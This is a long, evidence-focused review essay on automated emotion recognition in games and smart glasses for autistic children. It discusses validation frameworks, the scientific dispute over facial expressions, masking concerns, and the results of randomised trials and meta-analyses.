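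Ko, Kline and colleagues (2025), in *Abstention and Threshold Identification for Uncertainty Management in Clinical Decision Tools*, measured this trade-off in software that classifies children as autistic or not, using ratings of their behaviour made by people who watched videos of them. Across 1,031 children, the software was right 68.6% of the time when it had to decide every case, 76.3% when it could leave up to 30% of cases undecided, and 81.6% when it could leave up to half undecided. Ko and colleagues appear to have chosen the thresholds for leaving a case undecided on the same children they used to measure the gains, so the improvement would probably be somewhat smaller on new children.

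A threshold can also distort the feedback. The software that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built was less confident about neutral faces than about happy, sad, angry or disgusted ones. A single threshold for all emotions would therefore discard neutral results most often and make the child seem more emotional than without the threshold. Coverage can also differ greatly from child to child, as it did in the study by Gyori and colleagues. They had excluded children with visual or motor impairments or little experience with a mouse, so coverage in an ordinary classroom could be lower.

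Software can pass doubtful cases to a person instead of giving no answer. *Balancing Human and AI Features for Digital Autism Diagnostics from Home Videos* (Rasool and Washington, 2026) tested this on 100 home videos from the charades game *Guess What?*, half of which showed autistic children. Software labelled the emotion in each of 1,000 frames. When its confidence was below the threshold, or it could give no answer, trained crowd workers supplied the label. Another model then used the labels to classify each child as autistic or not.

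At a threshold of 0.9, people had to label 59.7% of the frames. The area under the curve was 0.76, compared with 0.54 for AI alone. The area under the curve is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen autistic child a higher score than a randomly chosen non-autistic child, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The share of autistic children the model identified rose from 51% at the lowest threshold to 66% at the highest, although results did not improve steadily in between.

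Rasool and Washington call the findings exploratory and say that they don't isolate the effect of the human labels. The task was also to classify autism rather than to teach, and a child in the middle of a game can't wait for crowd workers. If a game had to hand a similar share of attempts to the therapist or parent beside the child, that adult would be doing more than half of the judging, and the recogniser might add little.

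### Three steps to a valid measure

Goldsack and colleagues describe a general method, called V3, for checking whether a digital health measure is fit for its purpose. They designed it mainly for sensors in clinical trials, but it also suits a game that scores expressions.

In the first step, verification, engineers test the sensor on a bench against requirements they set in advance. For an expression game, they check that the camera delivers a sharp enough picture at a steady rate, including in a dim living room.

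Analytical validation then checks the algorithm against a reference measure in people like the product's intended users. For these games, the recogniser's output should be compared with good reference labels for autistic children of the right age. Goldsack and colleagues warn that manufacturers sometimes run this test only on a few healthy people in a laboratory. Similarly, developers trained and tested most of the recognisers in these games on adults or non-autistic children.

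Clinical validation means checking whether a result reflects something that matters for the people concerned. A boy's expression score in a game might rise from 40 to 60. To validate that score, researchers would have to show that children with higher scores are easier for their parents and classmates to understand. No one has published such a test for any of the expression games.

Bakker and colleagues describe a later version of the framework, V3+, which adds a check that people can use the product properly. The framework helps separate the reasons a recogniser might do worse at home than in the laboratory. If a bright window behind the child spoils the picture, the sensor needs more testing. If parents prop the tablet at the wrong angle, the problem is usability. If the child's expressions differ at home, the developers need to test the recogniser against reference labels there as well.

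A measure can pass all of these checks without helping anyone learn. Goldsack and colleagues treat whether using a tool improves people's health as a separate question, which they call clinical utility.

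## Whether an expression shows a feeling, and whose expressions count as correct

A recogniser's labels can match those of its human raters on every clip and still be wrong about how a child feels, because the raters saw only the child's face. People often feel an emotion without making the face that supposedly goes with it. This is mainly a problem for devices that label other people's feelings for a child. In a game where the child has to make an angry face, the problem is that someone must decide what an angry face looks like, and in ASC-Inclusion non-autistic adults made that decision.

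### The dispute over faces and feelings

Basic-emotion theory, usually associated with the psychologist Paul Ekman, holds that happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise each have a characteristic expression. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* recounts its best-known evidence, from Papua New Guinea. Researchers asked members of a community that had no writing to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died. Americans recognised the expressions with high accuracy, and the Papua New Guineans reliably recognised expressions posed by Americans. The theory allows that an angry person may leave out one movement, add another or hide the expression altogether, but it still holds that there is a standard angry face that identifies the emotion.

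In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the published evidence on whether faces reveal feelings. For a face to reveal a feeling, the link has to be reliable (angry people usually scowl) and specific (people who scowl are usually angry). The largest analysis they cite covers 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes, with a range of 11% to 35% for individual emotions. The correlation between the strength of the expression and the measured emotion was 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match.

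Barrett and colleagues consider this weak evidence of reliability. Specificity is mostly unknown, because few studies report how often people make the expected face without feeling the emotion. But people do scowl when they are confused or concentrating, and they can smile with crinkled eyes, supposedly the sign of real happiness, when they aren't happy.

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, reached a similar conclusion. They found an average co-occurrence of 0.13 when they counted only complete expressions and 0.23 when they also counted partial ones. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same analyses. It points out that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology. It also argues that the figure would have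 been higher if Durán and Fernández-Dols had included certain studies in their main analyses, such as those that compared the same person at different moments.

Both sides can be right about the numbers, because an association can be strong by the standards of psychology and still be too weak to infer from it what one person feels at one moment. Suppose a mother is angry in 100 out of 1,000 moments. She scowls in 22 of those, the average rate above, and also in 45 of the other 900 (an invented figure), when she is tired or reading small print. A scowl raises the chance that she is angry from 10% to 33%, so it is useful evidence. But even if glasses detected scowls perfectly and displayed "angry" at each one, they would be wrong about two times out of three and would miss 78 of her 100 angry moments.

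A more detailed description of the face might do better than six standard expressions. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* reports that 12 dimensions of facial expression distinguished between emotional experiences in 45,231 videos of people's reactions. This is good evidence that faces carry information about feelings, but a pattern across thousands of videos doesn't show how often software would be right about one person.

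According to *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception*, proponents of newer versions of basic-emotion theory accept that context changes how people read a face. In Barrett's rival theory of constructed emotion, people make a best guess from everything they can see. On either view, a device that analyses only the face misses information that people use. Kasari makes a similar complaint about teaching emotion names.

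### Asking for a face and reading a feeling

Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that researchers have confused several questions about expressions, including how accurately observers judge the feeling behind a face and how they respond to its appearance, regardless of what the person feels.

An expression game mostly has to assess how an expression looks to other people. A girl who is asked to look surprised in the ASC-Inclusion race isn't surprised, so the game only has to assess whether others would take her expression for surprise. Participants in the Papua New Guinea study were also posing, so its results support the idea that people share conventions about which expressions stand for which feelings.

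Glasses that name feelings rather than expressions can mislead a child even when they classify the expression correctly. If a boy's father smiles politely at a neighbour he dislikes and the glasses display "happy", the boy learns something false about how his father feels. A designer could avoid this by displaying "smiling" instead. The boy would then have to work out why his father was smiling, which is harder and probably more worth teaching.

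The dispute is still somewhat relevant to games. Barrett and colleagues note that teaching autistic people to recognise the standard expressions does not transfer well to real-world skills. This may be because people seldom make those faces outside the training material. A child who learns to pose a textbook scowl may find it useful for showing that she is angry, even if she never makes that face spontaneously.

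### How autistic expressions differ

*Positive, negative, neutral—or unknown?* explains that unusual emotional expression has been part of the formal criteria for diagnosing autism from the start. Autistic and non-autistic groups should therefore be expected to differ at least somewhat in how they express emotion. It is less clear whether other people can still read autistic people's expressions.

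Brewer, Biotti and colleagues (2015), in *Can Neurotypical Individuals Read Autistic Facial Expressions?*, took 486 still pictures from videos of 15 autistic and 12 non-autistic adults posing six emotions. Fourteen autistic and 13 non-autistic viewers saw most of these pictures for 0.8 seconds each and chose one of the six emotions. Guessing would give 17% correct answers, and the viewers identified the posed emotion in 54% of the non-autistic faces and 51% of the autistic ones, a small difference.

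The non-autistic viewers' results for ordinary poses, made without a mirror or any special instructions, were as follows.

| Emotion | Correct on non-autistic faces | Correct on autistic faces |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 88% | 67% |
| Sadness | 44% | 52% |
| Surprise | 44% | 46% |
| Fear | 28% | 36% |
| Disgust | 53% | 51% |
| Anger | 57% | 51% |

Only happiness shows a large gap, although the study was too small to establish that the size of the gap really differs between emotions. Autistic viewers also found autistic faces harder to read than non-autistic ones. Brewer and colleagues infer that each autistic person's expressions are unusual in their own way, rather than following a shared pattern. If so, a game that applies the same correction to every autistic child will not suit many of them.

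Brewer and colleagues also found that people's expressions were clearer when they could see themselves or were trying to convey the emotion to someone. Viewers recognised 49% of the ordinary poses, 53% of those people made while watching themselves on a screen, and 54% of those they made for the experimenter to guess. Autistic and non-autistic people benefited equally. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice may explain some of the gain, but an expression game should still have to work better than a mirror and a parent who guesses the emotion.

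Keating and colleagues measured facial movements in 4,896 posed expressions of anger, happiness and sadness from 25 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults. They transferred the movements to a standard computer-generated face to reduce the influence of face shape. The autistic participants showed anger more with the mouth and less with the eyebrows. Their smiles were smaller and involved the eyes less, and they tended to raise the upper lip more when posing sadness.

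Keating and colleagues suggest that autistic and non-autistic people may be "speaking a different language" with their faces. That comparison fits poorly with Brewer's results, because autistic people who shared a language should understand each other's expressions. Expressions may differ between the groups on average while also varying a great deal within each group.

Some of the variation is related to alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions that is common among autistic people. In Keating's data, people with more alexithymia made angry and happy faces that were less distinct from each other, and autism itself did not explain this. Trevisan, Bowering and Birmingham (2016), in *Alexithymia, but not autism spectrum disorder, may be related to the production*, showed emotional video clips to autistic and non-autistic children and measured their expressions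 with software. They also found that alexithymic traits, but not autistic traits, were associated with how much the children expressed.

Practising facial expressions might also help people recognise them. Keating and colleagues cite an experiment by Deriso and colleagues in which software rewarded people for activating the right action units. They improved more on a separate emotion recognition test than a control group that did another activity. This is encouraging for expression games, but it may not apply to autistic children. In their own study, Keating and colleagues found a relationship between how people moved their faces and how well they recognised emotions, but only in the non-autistic group.

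### When the feeling is the same

Studies of posed expressions don't show whether software treats autistic people differently when they really feel an emotion. Foster, Dunn and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancies between feeling and expressing*, filmed 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults as they recounted events that had made them mildly or strongly happy, sad or angry. The two groups reported feeling the emotions about equally strongly. The researchers then showed silent clips to 379 non-autistic observers and analysed the expressions with iMotions, a commercial recogniser.

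The software labelled mild expressions neutral more often for autistic people and positive more often for non-autistic people. This shows that a recogniser can respond differently to two groups who report the same strength of feeling. It doesn't prove that the software was more accurate for non-autistic people, because some of the mild emotions were sadness and anger, for which "positive" is also wrong. But a game with this bias might tell an autistic child to smile more when the child is already showing happiness in their own way.

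The human observers recognised happiness more accurately in the non-autistic participants, but sadness and anger more accurately in the autistic ones.

### The standard in ASC-Inclusion

ASC-Inclusion took the features it treated as correct from a survey of 40 non-autistic adults in Poland, and its examples from one actor. Marchi and colleagues report that the facial features largely matched the signature expressions in Ekman's work. They say the feedback is meant to help children "adjust their facial, vocal and gesture behaviour to that of prototypical manifestations".

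A survey like this shows what people think an emotion looks like, which is a reasonable starting point for a game about conventions. But 40 adults in one country are a narrow basis for a game that the project also tested in Britain, Sweden and Israel. Relying on one actor narrows it further, because a different actor might well have given the game a different angry face. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states in photographs* reports that actors responding to detailed scenarios in 13 categories of emotion portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency.

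Suppose a boy shows anger mostly with his mouth, as Keating's autistic participants tended to do. The software detects that he hasn't lowered his eyebrows and marks them on a picture of a face. His classmates may already know that he is angry, in which case following the hint makes his expression more conventional but no clearer, and could even make it less clear.

A fairer standard would be whether people understand the child. Developers could ask a mixed group of autistic and non-autistic people to name the emotion in each recording, and accept any expression that most of them read correctly. ASC-Inclusion can also collect expressions from a parent or carer to train its software further, which would at least bring the standard closer to how the people the child lives with express themselves.

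### Double empathy and masking

In the early 2010s the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued that misunderstanding between autistic and non-autistic people is mutual. He called this the double empathy problem. Keating and Cook, in *Facial expression production and recognition in autism spectrum disorders*, reviewed evidence that each group has difficulty recognising the other's facial expressions, which supports Milton's argument. Brewer's results complicate it, because autistic viewers had no advantage in recognising autistic people's expressions.

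The researcher Cheang told Medical Xpress (2024) that autistic people miss out on celebrating with others when nobody notices their happiness, and on support when nobody notices their sadness. This could be a reason to help a child express emotions more clearly, but it is equally a reason to teach the child's classmates, whom none of these games train. Telling people that someone is autistic may not be enough, because it made little difference to the observers in Foster's study.

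Another objection is that expression games may teach masking, the hiding of autistic traits to fit in or avoid stigma. *Fix the Feeling, Not the Face*, a post by an autistic writer on the blog Autism Answers Back, criticises EmotiPlay and *Mind Reading* for treating non-autistic expressions as correct. The writer calls the result "emotional erasure" and argues that a tool isn't support if it teaches a child to smile on cue without checking whether the child feels safe.

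Studies have found that autistic adults who mask more tend to have more anxiety and depression. These are correlations, and people who are already anxious may mask more. The studies also don't show that playing a game for a few weeks would lead a child to mask. But the worry is reasonable, because a game that praises a child for smiling, whatever the child feels, gives practice in part of masking.

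The objection is weaker for tools that teach only recognition. A girl can learn that her brother's slumped shoulders mean he is sad without changing her own expressions. *Mind Reading* is one such tool, and the controlled trials of EmotiPlay also measured recognition. These tools can still present one group's expressions as the only correct ones, but more varied examples could fix much of that.

Some families and autistic people also want help with these skills. All the families who completed the ASC-Inclusion programme thought it suited their child. Zolyomi and Snyder (2024), in *An Emotion Translator*, report that autistic people in earlier research wanted more insight into their own and other people's emotions. Some imagined tools for reading minds or swapping emotions with the person they were talking to.

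### What autistic adults want from the technology

Zolyomi and Snyder asked seven autistic adults aged 19 to 33 to help design an imaginary chat program that translates emotions the way other software translates languages. Each brought a conversation partner they trusted, such as a relative, boyfriend or teacher. The participants chose and changed the pictures that stood for their emotions, then tried them in a simple mock-up. The designers wanted the program to translate each person's way of expressing emotion without correcting it.

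The autistic participants were wary of technology said to understand emotions, but they saw value in using their own pictures in chats with non-autistic people. Zolyomi and Snyder conclude that users should control how and when such a system represents their emotions. The expression game in ASC-Inclusion gives the child little of that control, because its designers fixed the correct answers in advance.

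*You Feel Like You Kind of Walk Between the Two Worlds* describes focus groups about software that infers a person's emotional state from signals such as heart rate. Autistic participants raised concerns about consent, since some people might not want others to know their internal state. Some thought the software would be more useful for people with more complex needs than for those with a higher IQ. But one man said a heart-rate monitor would suit him well, because he often doesn't realise he is panicking until half an hour has passed.

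Both groups of participants were adults who could discuss their experiences at length, so their views may not match those of a seven-year-old or of someone who speaks little. They also considered technology that differed from the games and glasses. Still, their wish for control suggests a simple change to expression games, which could let children turn off corrections to their own faces and keep the lessons about other people's.

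## Randomised trials of games that teach children to recognise emotions

Researchers have tested these games' lessons about other people's emotions better than any other part. Randomised trials use chance to decide which children get the game, so the groups should differ only by luck at the start. Children who play usually end up moderately better at emotion recognition tests than children who don't. The few trials that tested people again months later mostly found that the advantage had gone, and there is little good evidence that the improvement helps children get on with others. These trials don't show whether recognisers work as teaching aids, since even the EmotiPlay trial did not test children's own expressions.

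### EmotiPlay in Britain, Israel and Sweden

In *Emotiplay*, Fridenson-Hayo, Berggren and colleagues (2017) first studied 15 autistic children in Britain, aged 6 to 9, with IQs in the normal range. The children played an early version of the game for at least two hours a week over eight weeks. Their parents received a booklet of activities to do at home, such as making an album of the family's emotions or playing "emotional detective".

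The children's average score on a body-language test rose from 14.3 to 18.7 out of 24. On a test that combined face, voice and body in a short social scene, their average rose from 11.1 to 13.5 out of 18. Parents also rated their children higher on the socialisation scale of the Vineland, a measure of everyday skills, but their answers on the SRS-2, a 65-item questionnaire about autistic traits, did not change significantly.

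There was no comparison group, so the game may not have caused these gains, and the body-language test was exactly the same both times.

The next phase did have a comparison group. The researchers randomly assigned 83 children in Israel and Sweden, also aged 6 to 9, to either an improved version of the game or a waiting list. The children on the waiting list continued their usual care and received the game after the second round of tests. Nine children, all from the game group, did not finish, and the analysis covers the other 74. Their average gains were as follows.

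| Test | Maximum score | Game group | Waiting group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 18 | +2.17 | +0.65 | 1.52 |
| Voices | 18 | +2.19 | +0.23 | 1.96 |
| Body language | 24 | +4.63 | +1.03 | 3.60 |
| Combined | 18 | +1.83 | +0.90 | 0.93 |

Across the four tests taken together, the game group improved significantly more than the waiting group. The difference on body language was substantial, at 15% of the maximum score. None of the actors in the face and combined tests appeared in the game, so some of the learning also carried over to new people. The voice and body-language tests used new recordings, but some were of actors from the game.

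The result for the combined test is much weaker. In their abstract, Fridenson-Hayo and colleagues state that players improved significantly more than the waiting children on every measure. But for the individual tests, they report only that the gain was significant in the game group and not in the waiting group, which doesn't show that the two gains differ. The 0.93-point difference on the combined test could easily be chance, since a rough calculation from their standard errors puts its uncertainty at about 0.76 points either way. This matters because the combined test is the closest of the four to real life, where face, voice and body come together.

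The Swedish results show why the trial needed a waiting group. Players' average scores on the combined test rose from 9.3 to 12.2, but the scores of children on the waiting list also rose, from 10.1 to 12.2, without the game.

Players in Israel had a larger advantage over the waiting group than players in Sweden did on all four tests. One possible reason is that the Israeli team gave children up to four extra weeks to finish the lessons, while the Swedish team added time only for whole weeks missed through illness or holidays. All the Israeli players in the analysis completed the curriculum, but some Swedish players did not.

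The nine dropouts were about one in five of the children assigned to the game. Some lost interest, some had parents who weren't motivated, and some left for medical reasons. They had similar ages, IQs and starting scores to the children who stayed, but leaving them out undoes part of the benefit of randomising, because children who would have grown bored with the game are missing from one group but not from the other. The results therefore apply best to children willing to keep playing for two months.

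### What parents reported

Israeli parents whose children played the game reported fewer autistic traits in them afterwards. Their SRS-2 scores fell by an average of 7.9 points on a scale that goes up to 195. Scores in the Swedish game group fell by only 0.4 points, and neither waiting group changed significantly. The researchers used only the part of the Vineland about relationships with other people, and found no effect in either country.

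The Israeli result may be real, since those children completed more of the lessons. But the parents knew whether their child had used the game, and Fridenson-Hayo and colleagues suggest that the parents may have started looking for the behaviours listed in the questionnaire. The trial cannot separate these explanations. It also had no follow-up, and the waiting children received the game straight after the second tests, which left no untrained group for comparison.

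Because the trial compared players with children on a waiting list, it also doesn't show how much the game's teaching contributed. Unlike the waiting children, those who played had an engaging activity for two hours a week, often with a parent's help, and practised answering questions about short clips.

### No test of the recognisers

Fridenson-Hayo and colleagues' description of the tested game mentions lessons, practice games, rewards and the parents' booklet, but no camera, microphone or software that assesses the child. The project paper by Marchi and colleagues describes the expression game and its recognisers as part of the platform, but doesn't report whether the children in the trial used them.

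It is therefore unclear whether the recognisers were switched on. Even if they were, the trial could not have shown what they added, because every child in the game group received the same package and no test asked the children to express an emotion. If a recogniser had rejected half of the children's good expressions, their scores for reading other people's faces might still have been the same.

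Publicity for the project could easily give a parent or teacher the mistaken impression that the trial tested the software's automated recognition of children's expressions. The Karolinska Institute, which ran the Swedish part of the trial, describes *ASC-Inclusion* as a platform that reads the user's gestures, face and voice. The project partner Autism-Europe says on its *ASC-Inclusion* page that EmotiPlay helps children "understand and express emotions", and then reports that children improved in emotion recognition and socialisation.

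Marchi and colleagues also describe the results more boldly than the trial paper. They write that the game improved socialisation in Britain, although Fridenson-Hayo's team warns that the change there may have happened without the game. In their conclusion, they claim "an evident generalised improvement in socialisation", even though the controlled phase found no effect on the Vineland. They rank the gains for body, voice and face but leave out the combined test, on which the game group's advantage was smallest. They also say the comparison group took part in conventional therapy, which sounds like a more demanding comparison than the actual one, a waiting list with usual care.

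The trial paper isn't always cautious either, concluding that EmotiPlay is effective. It also discloses plans to sell the game, with any royalties due to three of the authors going to their universities for autism research. These plans are a good reason to want a trial by a team with no stake in the product, though they don't invalidate the results.

### Pooling the trials

*Facial emotion training as an intervention in autism spectrum disorder* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis, combined the results of randomised trials with 595 autistic people and found a medium-sized average gain in emotion recognition. The gain did not last in the trials that tested people again later, and there was no general improvement in social skills.

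Two more recent meta-analyses were published in 2025. *Information Technology-Based Intervention on the Socio-Emotional Competence of Individuals with Autism Spectrum* (Yunshan Liu, Li and colleagues) covered interventions that used computers, phones, virtual reality or robots. *Efficacy of gamified digital health interventions for children and adolescents with autism* (Yuxin Liu, Ma and colleagues) covered only programs with game elements.

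| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Evidence pooled | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Emotion recognition | Randomised trials, 595 people | Medium |
| Yunshan Liu and colleagues | Emotion recognition | 20 results, some from uncontrolled studies | 0.805 |
| Yuxin Liu and colleagues | Emotional skills in general | 10 randomised trials, 537 children and adolescents | 0.56 |

The two Liu teams' averages are standardised mean differences, so 0.805 counts as large and 0.56 as medium. One reason they differ is that Yuxin Liu's team counted anxiety and emotion regulation as emotional skills, alongside tests of reading faces. A game can teach a child to recognise fear without making the child less anxious, so mixing these outcomes could raise or lower the average.

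Yunshan Liu's team included some studies that only compared the same people before and after training, which can make the effect look larger. In the Swedish results on EmotiPlay's combined test, dividing the players' gain by the spread of scores before training gives an effect of about 0.9. Subtracting the waiting group's gain reduces it to about 0.2. Comparing the two groups' final scores gives zero, because both averaged 12.2.

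The effect size that reviewers take from a single controlled trial can vary widely depending on which test they choose. Calculated from the final scores in Israel and Sweden together, EmotiPlay's effect size is about 0.7 for body language, 0.4 for voices, 0.3 for faces and 0.1 for the combined test. If reviewers include only one of these in their average, readers can't tell from the final figure which one they chose.

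Yunshan Liu and colleagues also found signs of publication bias in the results on recognition, so 0.805 is probably too high. Individual results ranged from zero to about 2.1, and 8 of the 20 were not statistically significant. Participants were aged from 4 to 30. For a game aimed at children, I would trust the lower figure of 0.56 more, although the trials behind it also have weaknesses.

Yuxin Liu and colleagues checked all 21 trials in their review for flaws that could distort the results, such as poor randomisation, missing data or raters who knew which group a child was in. They rated one trial as low risk for bias, nine as raising some concerns and eleven, including EmotiPlay's, as high risk. The figure of 0.56 for emotional skills comes from ten trials, none of which was rated low risk. The team judged the certainty of that figure to be moderate, which seems a little high.

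The two teams disagree about which technology works best. In Yunshan Liu's analysis, which covered all kinds of emotional outcomes, desktop computers did much better than virtual reality and robots. In Yuxin Liu's, games played with motion sensors or virtual reality did slightly better than ordinary computer games. Both results are weak evidence about the equipment, because the studies differed in many other ways. The apparent advantage of sensor games is also no evidence for emotion recognisers, because a sensor can track a child's arm to control a game without judging what the child is feeling.

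Who runs the sessions may matter more. Yunshan Liu and colleagues found an average effect of 1.14 when researchers or therapists delivered the training and 0.56 when parents or teachers did. These averages come from different studies with different children, so who delivered the training may not explain the whole difference. But many of these games are meant for home use, and results from a clinic with a trained therapist could easily overstate the benefit there.

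The evidence also comes mostly from boys without intellectual disabilities. About 15% of the participants in Yuxin Liu's review were girls, and the EmotiPlay trial in Israel and Sweden had 8 girls among its 74 children. The participants in an older review of 13 randomised trials were mostly boys with IQs above 70. Children with intellectual disabilities may need a quite different kind of game.

### Comparing a game with another game

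An active control is a comparison group that does something equally engaging, so that attention and expectations are more evenly matched. In six of the ten trials behind Yuxin Liu's figure for emotional skills, this group did another digital activity. The average is therefore unlikely to come entirely from children enjoying extra time on a computer.

*Zirkus Empathico* is a German game that children play with a parent's help. *Fostering Socio-Emotional Competencies in Children with Autism using a Parent-Assisted Serious Game* (Kirst, Diehm and colleagues, 2020) describes the data from a trial with 82 autistic children aged 5 to 10, who used either this game or a different digital program for six weeks. The analysis included every randomised child, including any who dropped out, whereas the EmotiPlay trial excluded dropouts from its results.

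Right after the training, the *Zirkus Empathico* group was ahead by 0.50 on emotion recognition and by 0.71 on parent-rated empathy. Three months later, neither advantage was detectable. Some other measures, including emotional awareness and autistic traits, showed moderate benefits. Since parents took part in the training, their ratings may partly reflect what they hoped to see. The researchers also collected ratings from teachers, who were less involved, but Yuxin Liu and colleagues still rated the trial at high risk of bias.

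The same game seems to help young children in general. In *A randomized controlled trial on the digital socio-emotional competence training Zirkus Empathico*, Naumann, Bayer and colleagues (2023) tested it on 74 preschoolers from the general population and found an advantage of 0.57 in emotion recognition, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 1.1. A school could therefore offer the game to a whole class, which would avoid singling out the autistic pupils.

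Results for *The Transporters*, an animated series about vehicles with human faces, have varied between countries. *From Self-Regulation to Function* (So, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a trial that used a *Thomas the Tank Engine* DVD as an active control. *Thomas* suits this role because it also features friendly vehicles with faces, so any advantage for *The Transporters* is more likely to come from its lessons about emotions. According to the review *Enhancing Emotional Intelligence in Autism Spectrum Disorder Through Intervention*, Australian children who watched *The Transporters* got better at recognising emotions but did not keep the improvement.

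### A sham-controlled study of adults

Reed, Bastiani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the effectiveness of multi-session online emotion recognition training in autistic adults*, matched the real and sham training especially closely. They analysed data from 184 adults who identified as autistic and did four short online training sessions over about two weeks. In the real training, participants saw a face for one second and chose one of six emotions, trying again after a wrong answer until they got it right. The sham training was the same, except that participants named the colours of rectangles. Faces ranged from neutral to full expressions, and rectangles from grey to full colour, so both tasks included hard examples.

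In the main test, participants saw 48 pictures of the face used in training, each for about a seventh of a second, and got no feedback. The team repeated this test two weeks after the last session, and also tested participants with a new face at the end of training. The scores below are adjusted for age, gender and education.

| Test | Real training | Sham training |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67% | 67% |
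| After four sessions | 81% | 69% |
| After four sessions, new face | 78% | 72% |
| Two weeks after training | 79% | 71% |

Accuracy rose by 14 percentage points (about seven more correct answers) with the real training and by 2 points with the sham. Getting used to the test can't explain the difference. But the advantage was only half as large on the new face, so the participants had probably learned partly about emotions in general and partly about one man's face. That face was an average of 12 people's photographs, and both faces were white, so the study is a fairly narrow test of transfer.

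Outside the task, the results were mixed. Scores on ten questions about social skills did not differ meaningfully between the groups straight after training or two weeks later. This isn't very surprising, because the questions come from a questionnaire about autistic traits, which are unlikely to change in two weeks.

The participants also rated from 0 to 100 whether their social contact had become more frequent. Straight after training, the groups' average ratings were similar, at 20 and 17. Two weeks later, the average was 38 after the real training and 28 after the sham. People who had practised with faces were also more likely to think they had become better at recognising emotions. These answers are encouraging, but while a sham like this controls well for practice and feedback, it controls less well for expectations, because someone who has spent four sessions naming colours may well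 guess that it won't help them understand people.

The study's applicability to autistic children is also uncertain. Only 48% of the real-training group and 29% of the sham group reported a formal diagnosis, and all participants were adults who could complete an online study on their own. Like the clip-based games, the training did not use automated emotion recognition.

### Lasting gains and daily life

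Yuxin Liu and colleagues found a small to medium average effect of 0.45 on social skills across seven trials with 340 children, but rated the certainty of this result as low. It seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found no general social improvement, but some of the games in Liu's more recent review taught social skills directly, and most of the measures were questionnaires for parents or teachers.

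One of the seven trials tested *Secret Agent Society*, a game that teaches social skills. Beaumont, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of a Video Gaming-Based Social Skills Program for Children*, assigned 35 autistic children to it and 35 to a game that trains thinking skills. Both groups played for ten weeks with a caregiver's support. The improvement in social skills was large enough that removing this trial lowers the pooled effect from 0.45 to 0.34. If the aim is for a child to get on better with classmates, teaching social skills directly may work better than teaching emotion names and hoping those skills follow.

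A much larger set of trials on a related skill supports the same conclusion. A meta-analysis by So and colleagues pooled 25 randomised trials, with 1,655 autistic children and young people, of programmes for managing emotions, attention and behaviour. The average effect was 0.76 on everyday skills close to what the programme had taught and 0.25 on more distant ones. The contrast was weaker among trials with active controls, but the effects on distant skills were still positive. Emotion recognition games may have different effects, since few of these programmes taught recognition alone. Still, a game that raises test scores by a medium amount could plausibly have an effect on daily life too small for a trial of 74 children to detect.

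## The randomised trial of smart glasses that name other people's emotions

Superpower Glass names other people's emotions for the child wearing it, so the child can learn during daily life. In a randomised trial with 71 autistic children, parents of those who used the glasses reported a larger improvement in social skills than parents in the comparison group. But the children who used the glasses did not do significantly better on either of two emotion recognition tests, and the improvement their parents had reported was gone six weeks later. The trial is probably the most direct test so far of a recogniser as a teaching aid, but it can't show whether the recogniser itself helped.

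### How the glasses work

Google Glass has an outward-facing camera, a small display at the edge of the wearer's view and a speaker that sends sound through the bones of the skull. Dennis Wall, a Stanford professor and the trial's senior author, describes the engineering with two colleagues in *Upgraded Google Glass Helps Autistic Kids "See" Emotions* (2020). The team first tried to run the recogniser on the glasses, but they overheated and automatically slowed the video, so the team moved the work to a phone. The glasses now send video to the phone over Wi-Fi, and the phone finds the face, classifies the expression and sends back the result. Because the connection carries only low-resolution video, the glasses zoom in on each new face.

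When the software finds a face, the border of the display turns green. The child then sees an emoji or a word, hears a voice name the emotion, or both. The eight categories are happy, sad, angry, scared, surprised, disgusted, neutral and "meh", the team's child-friendly name for contempt.

The team adjusts the recogniser to each family member, which takes about five minutes per person, because software that works on most people may still fail consistently on a child's parents. Even with this step, accuracy in the trial was 72%, according to *Occhiali ad alta tecnologia per il miglioramento della socializzazione nei bambini* (Bertoldi, Brutti and colleagues, 2020), an appraisal in an Italian paediatric journal. If accuracy was the same at home, more than one label in four was wrong.

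Families can choose from three activities. In Capture the Smile, the glasses prompt the child to find an emotion, such as a happy face, and the child has to get someone to make that face, perhaps by telling a joke. The glasses respond only when the software detects the requested emotion. In Free Play, the family does whatever it likes while the glasses name emotions. In Guess the Emotion (unrelated to the Genoa body-movement game of the same name), a parent acts out one of the eight emotions, the child guesses, and the parent enters the child's answer on the phone.

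Guess the Emotion doesn't use the recogniser, as Daniels, Schwartz and colleagues (2018) explain in *Exploratory study examining the at-home feasibility of a wearable tool*. It doesn't need to, because the parent already knows the answer. The trial used the same arrangement, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Superpower Glass Improves Socialization in Children with Autism*. A family could play this guessing game without any equipment, but it was the most popular activity in the trial, with 39.8% of sessions, compared with 36.4% for Free Play and 23.8% for Capture the Smile.

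### The pilot with 14 families

Daniels and colleagues, from the same Stanford team, first sent the glasses home with families in 2016. Of the 24 families who signed up, five withdrew before using the glasses at home. The researchers excluded another five for using them fewer than the required three times a week. The remaining 14 families had the glasses for an average of ten weeks and used them for nearly seven hours in all.

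The children's average score on the SRS-2, a parent questionnaire about autistic traits, fell from 80.1 to 72.9. Scores above 75 count as severe and scores below 60 as normal. Because the scores are standardised, the drop can't be compared with the raw points in the EmotiPlay trial. No child's score got worse. Twelve of the 14 families also said that their child made more eye contact when not wearing the glasses, and one parent wrote that it was "almost like a switch was turned".

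Eleven of the children also took a test called the Emotion Guessing Game before and after. An examiner acts out 40 expressions, five for each of the eight categories, and the child names them. The average score rose from 28.5 to 38.0, close to the maximum.

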